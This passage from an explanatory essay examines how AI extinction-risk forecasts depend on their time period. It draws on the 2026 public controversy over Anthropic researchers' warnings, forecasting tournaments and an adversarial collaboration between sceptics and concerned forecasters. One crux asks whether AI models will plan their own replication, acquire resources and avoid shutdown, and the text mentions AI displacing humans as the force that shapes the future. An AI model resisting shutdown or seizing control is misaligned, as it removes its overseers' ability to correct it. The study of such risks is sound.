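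Each respondent should see only one version, because someone who sees two will make their answers differ. It would also help to ask the group given no period what period they had assumed, after they have answered. The survey team already tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, so it could learn something about these assumptions before running the survey.

Rounding to whole numbers may hide some of the effect. A respondent who believes that the risk is 1% over a century and 0.1% over a decade might write 1% for both, or 0% for the decade. The form of the answer can also make a large difference when the risk is small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from people who first saw the odds of other rare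 events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the survey's 5% medians reflect real guesses that low, because someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%.

In the FAQ, Grace also argues that if the median researcher gives 5% for the next 100 years, the median for all time must be at least 5%. That is right if the researchers took the 100-year limit into account. If they ignored it, the 5% is still some evidence about the risk in general, but poor evidence about the risk in the next 100 years.

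### The September 2026 controversy

People also mixed up different periods in public when extinction risk from AI reached its largest audience so far. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable AI, wrote that it could happen "in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

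The three colleagues thought they were agreeing, but they named three different periods, and only Hubinger also gave a probability. Coxon and Marks said "could", which is compatible with almost any probability above zero. They stated a period but no risk, while the usual P(doom) is a risk with no period stated.

Two days later Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, as Emily Forlini reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). As the story spread, writers mixed up the periods. The headline of Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) attributes to Coxon, the researcher who quit, the date that follows from Hubinger's post. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made the opposite mistake. She quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" accurately but, a few paragraphs later, restated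 it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Axios opened by saying that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". The periods are easy to confuse because "the next decade" and "the end of the decade" sound alike, though the dates they referred to were six or seven years apart.

The slip changes the forecast considerably. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year if the rate is constant. Assigning the same 10% to the period before 2030 roughly triples the yearly rate, and if that rate continued, the risk over ten years would be 27%. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was more careful and pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

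Some replies addressed only the shorter period. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus titled his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), after a television interview in which Coxon suggested that humans might not be here in five years. Someone could accept the claim in that title and still agree with Hubinger if they expected the danger to come between 2030 and 2036.

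A clearer time horizon wouldn't satisfy two other critics, who did not object to the dates. Forlini objected that Coxon had offered no proof, no specific examples and nothing for the public or regulators to act on. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to giving any probability, arguing that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a record of predicting one.

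Gold's objection does, however, raise the possibility that some estimates don't depend on the period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that inside an AI lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. If "10%" means something like "I can't rule this out and I take it very seriously", the speaker would give the same number for a decade as for a century. Converting it into a yearly rate would then make it look more precise than it is.

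The same article compares Hubinger giving his figure to a Boeing safety chief announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Passengers usually think about danger per flight, while Hubinger was talking about ten years. Spread evenly over that period, his 10% is about 1 in 35,000 per day. As in the seat-belt example, the risk sounds much less alarming when stated for the shorter period, but it is still far higher than the risk of a commercial flight.

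### Published figures beside their periods

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists P(doom) figures for twelve well-known people, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but gives no time period for any of them. Grey and Segerie warn that many experts don't specify one, which makes the figures hard to compare.

People can also drop the period when they repeat a figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, appears in that list and in Axios with a 10–20% chance and no date. The Guardian reported the same figure in December 2024 as a chance over the next three decades. A missing period in a list is therefore weak evidence that the person never gave one.

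The table below puts some of these figures beside estimates that do have dates. The last column converts each into a risk per decade, assuming a constant hazard rate from the time of the estimate to the end of the period.

| Whose estimate | Stated risk | Period | Risk per decade at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Next three decades | 3–7% |
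| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | By 2070 | Over 2% |
| Surveyed researchers (mean), 2023 | 14.4% | Next 100 years | 1.5% |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | About 10% | This century | About 1% |
| Surveyed researchers (mean), 2023 | 16.2% | None | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | None in Axios | Unknown |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | None in Grey and Segerie | Unknown |
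| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Over 95% | None in Grey and Segerie | Unknown |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Under 0.01% | None in Grey and Segerie | Unknown |

Some of these estimates are about different events. Hubinger's is about AI killing all humans, Carlsmith's is about existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and Amodei's is about things going "really, really badly".

Hubinger's estimate implies a higher risk per decade than even the top of Hinton's range, although Hinton looks at least as worried when the periods are left out. Ord and Hubinger both say "10%", but the risks per decade implied by their estimates differ by about a factor of ten.

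The estimates are often close to 10%, whether the period is ten, thirty, fifty or a hundred years. Period neglect would produce that pattern, but so would real disagreement, since these people made their estimates years apart and expect advanced AI at different times. A handful of famous estimates isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That requires asking the same kind of people about different periods, as in the experiment above.

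People have occasionally suggested the period as an explanation for a gap between groups' estimates. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a commenter wondered why 44 respondents had given estimates so unlike earlier ones from people at the same organisations. The commenter suggested, as one possibility among several, that many of the earlier estimates covered only the next 100 years or so, and that the people who gave them may have doubted that transformative AI would arrive in that time. Differences in how the questions defined the catastrophe could also explain the gap.

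### What does 10% a decade mean by 2100?

The obvious way to compare Hubinger's figure with an estimate for the century is to extend it. If each decade carries a 10% risk, the chance of getting through one is 0.9. About 7.4 decades remained between September 2026 and 2100, so the chance of catastrophe by then is

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

The public could therefore hear the same belief as "10%" or "54%", and based on the flood studies, 54% would frighten people more.

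But it probably isn't the same belief, because Hubinger doesn't seem to assume a constant rate. He described the risk from existing models as low, as GDN Online reported, but worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) also includes his remark about current risks. On that view, the danger is mostly a step risk, concentrated in a few years when AI starts to improve itself.

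Two people could hold this view and both put the risk at 10% for the next decade, but give very different risks for the century. One might think the transition has an 80% chance of coming by 2036 and, if it comes, a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, for a risk of 10%. If they also think the transition is almost certain by 2100, their risk for the century is only about 12.5%. The other might think the transition has a 20% chance of coming by 2036 and, if it comes, a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, which also makes 10%. If they put the chance of a transition by 2100 at 95%, their risk for the century is 47.5%.

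Converting a risk to a shorter period is no more reliable. If the rate is constant, Hubinger's 10% becomes about 3% by the start of 2030. But someone who thinks AI can't begin to seriously improve itself before 2032 would say nearly zero, while someone who expects it in 2028 could put most of the 10% before 2030. To convert a risk from one period to another, you need to know when the speaker expects the transition, which a P(doom) doesn't include even when it comes with a date.

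## Do experts and superforecasters disagree less about later dates?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100, so their forecasts can be compared without converting from one period to another. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was smaller for 2100 than for 2030, but the gap in percentage points was larger. The experts' estimate was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 8 times for 2100, while the percentage-point gap was more than a hundred times wider for 2100.

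### How do you reward a forecast about 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results the following July as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives those two numbers the other way round, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

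Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to face each other's arguments. In the fourth, every team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words in total, and won cash prizes if their teammates voted their explanations the most useful.

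The lead author, Ezra Karger, explains the incentives in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. That doesn't work for 2100, because few people will think harder today for ten dollars at the end of the century, and nobody could collect a bonus for correctly forecasting extinction. So for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded participants for the accuracy of their predictions of the two groups' forecasts.

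*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) sets out the idea that you can measure how well someone predicts other forecasters even when you can't measure how well they predict the world. There is some evidence that scoring people this way makes their forecasts more accurate. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers to short-range questions were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups beat those with no incentive. But nobody knows whether that carries over to events 80 years away. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the report mainly uses participants' own forecasts, which earned them nothing directly.

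The choice of participants could have widened or narrowed the gap. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, chosen from about 500 applicants, and says that some had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. But the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong. Both absences would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

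### Two measures of the same gap

Hadshar gives the median answers of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters for two outcomes. "Extinction" means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last two columns here are calculated from these medians.

| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
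|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.87 |

Karger thinks the right measure depends on what you are doing with the forecasts. Ratios matter for cost-benefit analysis, where you multiply a probability by the size of the loss. Suppose a safety programme would remove one-hundredth of the extinction risk, and count only the roughly eight billion people alive today. For the risk by 2030, the experts' median implies that the programme would save 16,000 lives on average, and the superforecasters' median implies 80. For the risk by 2100, the figures are 2.4 million and about 300,000. A funder comparing the programme with other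 ways of saving lives would therefore get costs per life that differ 200-fold using the 2030 forecasts and 8-fold using the 2100 forecasts.

The ratio is also roughly how strong evidence would have to be to move someone from one group's forecast to the other's. Moving from the superforecasters' forecast for 2030 to the experts' would take evidence about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction by then as if it isn't. For 2100, the evidence would have to be about 8 times as likely.

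Percentage points matter when someone wants to keep a risk below a fixed level. Karger's example is a government that wants the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to be under 5%. The superforecasters would say it already is, while the experts would want to cut the risk by more than half. The difference in percentage points also shows how many lives are at stake in trusting the wrong group, which in the safety programme example is about 16,000 for 2030 and 2.1 million for 2100.

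For some decisions, neither measure matters much. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, to divide $50 billion from scratch.

The ratio for 2030 is the least trustworthy number in the table because it depends on the superforecasters' median being one in a million. If they had said one in 100,000, the ratio would have been 20, and the difference in percentage points would have barely changed. Karger says there is very little research on whether people can tell such small probabilities apart. In the experiment that showed members of the public the odds of being killed by lightning, their median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million. When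 the researchers later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that forecasts of this kind mislead policymakers. That seems about right for the 2030 ratio of 200, but too strong for the finding that experts are several times more worried than superforecasters about this century.

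### Why the two measures can move in opposite directions

The gap between two groups' cumulative probabilities grows over any period to which the more worried group assigns more risk, even if the groups disagree no more about that period than about earlier ones. For example, Finn thinks AGI is a hundred times less dangerous than Clara does. His estimate is 15.8 percentage points below hers for 2040 and 19.4 points below hers for 2100, even though their underlying disagreement is the same for both dates.

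The ratio behaves like an average. Let R(T) be the experts' risk by time T divided by the superforecasters', and let r be the same ratio for only the risk that each group adds between T₁ and T₂. Then

R(T₂) = w × R(T₁) + (1 − w) × r

where w is the share of the superforecasters' risk by T₂ that they had already counted by T₁. The ratio falls whenever the groups are closer about the added period than about what came before. Between 2050 and 2100 the experts' median for extinction rises by 1.9 points and the superforecasters' by 0.35, so r is about 5.4. The superforecasters had counted only 8% of their total by 2050, so the earlier ratio of 37 gets very little weight and the new one is about 8. (Subtracting medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believes.)

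Arithmetic alone does not make the ratio fall steadily at later dates. Hadshar separately lists the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, and their extinction ratio rises from 3 in 2030 to 40 in 2050, then falls to about 3 in 2100. That subgroup has only five experts, so the rise and fall may be noise, but it still shows that a steady decline isn't automatic.

In the full groups, the falling ratio probably reflects a real difference in timing. The superforecasters put 92% of the century's extinction risk after 2050, compared with 63% for the experts. Some of this difference could come from the superforecasters expecting advanced AI later. According to Karger, the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and the median expert in 2046. But if that 14-year lag were the only difference, the superforecasters'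 risk by 2100 should match the experts' risk by 2086, which is about 2.5% if you draw a straight line between the experts' answers. The superforecasters' actual estimate was 0.38%. For catastrophe, the timing hardly differs, with 66% of the superforecasters' risk and 58% of the experts' falling after 2050.

A disagreement purely about timing would also eventually shrink. Clara and Dev, who differ only on when AGI will arrive, are 14 points apart for 2040 and less than two points apart for 2100. In the tournament, the gap was still growing at the last date asked about. In a follow-up survey that also asked about 2200, 78 superforecasters and 23 experts gave the chance of human extinction assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200, while the experts' was 6% and 7%. The gap narrows from five points to four, and from a ratio of 6 to just over 2.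 A one-point change is too small to support a firm conclusion with so few experts, but it is what you'd expect if the superforecasters think the same dangers will take longer to arrive.

Whether the four months of debate narrowed the disagreement also depends on the measure. In the first stage, the median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The difference roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger describes the ratio as about tenfold both before and after, and is wary of reading much into the change, partly because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

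These figures are also medians, and individuals can be much further apart. For a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. One side put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

### The picture in 2026

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

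The panel used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked about catastrophes from any source and ones directly caused by AI. Respondents answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. The median experts' answers for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

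| Date | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so we can't tell from it whether they and the superforecasters have moved closer. But the experts' medians for the two scenarios follow much the same pattern. At later dates, the ratio between them falls and then levels off, while the difference keeps growing. The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but far too low for 2030.

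Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

The 10% for 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the two groups are too different for this to show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure comes from about 30 people who volunteered for a four-month tournament on existential risk. The 2026 panel is larger and broader, and it was asked about set scenarios.

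In the rapid scenario, these experts had to assume that AI as good as the best humans exists by 2030, well before most of them expect it (the panel's median date for AGI is 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute). They still put half of the century's risk after 2050. If they meant it, they expect the danger to last more than a few years after the technology arrives. Two people could therefore agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still misunderstand each other about its risk if one means the next twenty years and the other means the century.

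Experts and superforecasters barely disagree about smaller disasters. The panel asked for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also both said that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035.

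Multiplying those medians gives the superforecasters about 17.5% for 2031, 35% for 2035 and 70% for 2050, and the experts 15.5%, 31% and 62%. The gap grows from two points to four to eight, even though the ratio stays at 1.13 and the two groups agree completely about timing. So a widening gap in percentage points is poor evidence of a deepening disagreement. The results also suggest that in 2022 the groups disagreed more about how bad things could get than about whether AI would do serious harm.

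### Does accuracy so far say who is right about 2100?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened, and a longer summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the figures. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on four questions. Three were about scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and the fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

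| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but they did worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat a simple rule that extended the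 existing trend.

The AI results are a good reason to move both groups' expected dates for advanced AI earlier, and the superforecasters' by more. That would raise the estimates for 2030 and 2050 more than those for 2100, because most of the superforecasters who expected advanced AI around 2060 already assumed it would arrive before 2100. The four results are not independent evidence, since they all reflect the same fast improvement in language models.

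The benchmarks have little bearing on how dangerous advanced AI will be. The Institute split participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and found no clear relationship between accuracy and views on risk by 2100, with all correlations close to zero. We therefore can't conclude from the superforecasters' poor showing on AI progress that 0.38% is too low, or from their general record that 3% is too high.

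Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about distant dates. Karger and colleagues say this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassing result is far enough in the future, which could explain why the two sides differed so much about the long run. The pattern also fits an explanation Karger gave 80,000 Hours, that a flat line and an exponential curve look much the same at the start. Someone who sincerely expects AI to improve exponentially would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The tournament results aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and the first could apply just as well to sceptics, who are equally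 safe from being proved wrong about distant dates.

More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Questions like that can show who was right about the speed of AI. The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to test by waiting. If someone today thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right number for 2100, humanity's survival to that date would raise their confidence in the superforecasters' number only from 50% to 50.7%.

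## What happened when both sides were asked about the next thousand years?

Superforecasters and AI experts were still far apart at the end of the 2022 tournament, and some readers suspected that the two groups had never properly understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They call the method adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

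Eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants took part. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to say more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

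Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, whose views they had to summarise. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them.

Both sides' forecasts changed little. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started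 to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

A few people changed their forecasts because they reconsidered the time period. One sceptic went from 0.05% to 0.07% after considering that 77 years is a very long time. Another went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. So people can interpret a stated date differently, though these changes were tiny compared with the gap between the groups.

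### How much could events before 2030 settle?

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which in this project meant questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour each on four more, one of which extended to 2070.

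For every crux, each person gave the probability that it would come true, P(C), and their risk of existential catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). The risk if it didn't come true, P(U|¬C), follows from those two numbers and the person's overall risk, P(U):

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux in two ways. Its "value of information" is how much the answer should change one person's forecast, on average. Its "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between two people. Their measure of disagreement is a sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard way of comparing probabilities. For two people who give probabilities p and q, it simplifies to

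D = (p − q) × log₁₀[ p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) ]

This measure multiplies the difference between the two probabilities by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. In the 2022 tournament, these two ways of measuring the gap moved in opposite directions.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair on the longer version of this question were two people whom the study calls Blake and Yael:

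| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it doesn't, they will disagree less. To weigh the two cases, Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds on the crux, which gives a 22% chance that it comes true. D then falls from 0.493 to an average of 0.466, so the crux closes about 5% of the gap. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The study gives 21.5, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7.)

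A single crux can't do much to narrow a disagreement, because it is mathematically inconsistent to expect an answer to move your own forecast in a particular direction. Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by her own 31.5%, average to exactly her original 22.9%. Almost all of the expected narrowing in percentage points comes from replacing her 31.5% with 22%, that is, from the chance that Blake is closer to the truth about METR's findings. One sceptic discovered this rule during the project. They told someone on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

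Low forecasts are especially hard to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%.

Some cruxes would push the groups further apart. The strongest was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. But the researchers probably won't say this, and the concerned participants would then become more worried, so the answer should widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

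Even a major success for AI in mathematics would do little to bring the two sides together. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant a 10% chance, that AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. Assuming it did, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, the same as their median forecasts at the end of the project.

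Participants may not react to events as they predicted. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts when policymakers started paying attention. The conditional forecasts could also change a lot with more thought. If a pair of escalating AI disasters happened before 2030, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe afterward at 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. Nobody forecast what would follow if several cruxes came true together, which might close more of the gap than any one of them. Still, most of the disagreement about 2100 doesn't seem to be a disagreement about the next few years.

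### The survey that reached 3023

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about longer periods and a wider set of harms. They listed six bad outcomes:

- people use AI to cause human extinction;
- AI causes extinction intentionally;
- AI causes extinction without anyone, human or AI, intending it;
- AI causes the population to fall below half its 2023 level, without extinction;
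- people's deliberate misuse of AI makes life very bad for most of humanity;
- AI makes life very bad for most of humanity without people intending it.

"Very bad" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

Participants gave the chance that at least one of the six would happen in each of three periods, and the chance that none would happen in the next thousand years. The medians were:

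| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

So the concerned group put the risk for the whole thousand years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, a much smaller difference than 20% against 0.12%. (It isn't quite agreement. The median sceptic's 70% for "none" was above the 75th percentile of the concerned group's answers.)

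The two groups expect the danger at different times. Converting the medians to constant yearly rates within each period gives the concerned group 0.56% a year until 2100, 0.05% a year in the following century and 0.002% a year after that. For the sceptics, the rates are 0.10%, 0.14% and 0.03%. The concerned participants expect one dangerous transition that will be over by 2100, while the sceptics think the 22nd century will be the most dangerous. If you asked only about the years after 2100, the sceptics would be the more worried side, with a rate about three times the concerned group's in the 22nd century and more than fifteen times afterwards.

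These rates are rough, partly because the sceptics' medians for the three periods sum to 39.6%, while their median for "none" implies a total of 30%. Medians don't have to add up, so the mismatch doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. Suppose three people give 10% and 0%, 0% and 10%, and 10% and 10% for two periods. The median for each period is 10%, so the medians sum to 20%, but the median of the three people's totals is 10%. Only the individual answers would show how each sceptic divided the probability between periods, and the data file described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository covers only the forecasts on cruxes.

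How close the groups look depends on which total is used. Using 30% as the sceptics' total puts them ten points below the concerned group over the thousand years. Adding up each group's medians for the three periods instead gives 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group, so the ten-point gap disappears.

Both sides thought that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, would very probably exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% probability and the median concerned participant 88%. The difference in timing comes from what they expected to follow. The concerned group's median year for AI having displaced humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the sceptics answered "never". There were so few sceptics, and their answers varied so widely, that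 a different group of them might have given a median centuries earlier or later than 2450, but probably not one near 2045.

### Longer period or wider harms?

The thousand-year question extended the period from 2100 to 3023 and also added harms that fall far short of existential catastrophe, so the answers alone don't show that the groups mostly agree once they consider a long enough period. Participants also estimated the risk of the six outcomes before 2100, which lets us look at the two changes separately. They had also answered a question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which falls between the narrow set of harms and the wide one.

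| Outcome and date | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the set of harms reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6, a factor of about 36. Lengthening the period then reduces it to 1.3, a factor of about 3.5. Because ratios multiply, it is fair to compare these reductions on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold difference counts the same. The original gap on that scale is 2.22 (log₁₀ 167). Widening the set of harms removes 1.56 of this (70%) and lengthening the period removes 0.54 (24%). The remaining 6% is the difference between 30% and 40%.

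Measured in percentage points, the groups came together entirely because of the longer period. Widening the set of harms increased the gap from 20 points to 27, because the concerned group also finds the wider set more likely. Lengthening the period then cut the gap to 10. The added harms were the main reason the groups came together only if the gap is measured as a ratio.

The 70% also depends on how low the sceptics' first estimate was. If the median sceptic had said 0.5% instead of 0.12%, widening would account for 59% of the gap and lengthening for 34%. Individual sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, so a slightly different group could easily have had a median of 0.5%.

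A bigger problem is that nobody asked about extinction or existential catastrophe alone over the thousand years. We therefore know how the gap changes when the question is widened to cover more outcomes and then extended to a longer period, but not when the period is extended first. Suppose the concerned group would put the risk of existential catastrophe over the thousand years at 22%. If the sceptics would say 0.5%, the ratio would still be 44, and lengthening the period would have closed only 26% of the original gap. If they would say 10%, the ratio would be 2.2, and lengthening the period would have closed about 85%. The sceptics' published answers don't rule out either number. With one more question, we would have learned far more about how much of the dispute over extinction is about time.

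It also matters which harms each side has in mind. These are the median answers for each of the six before 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
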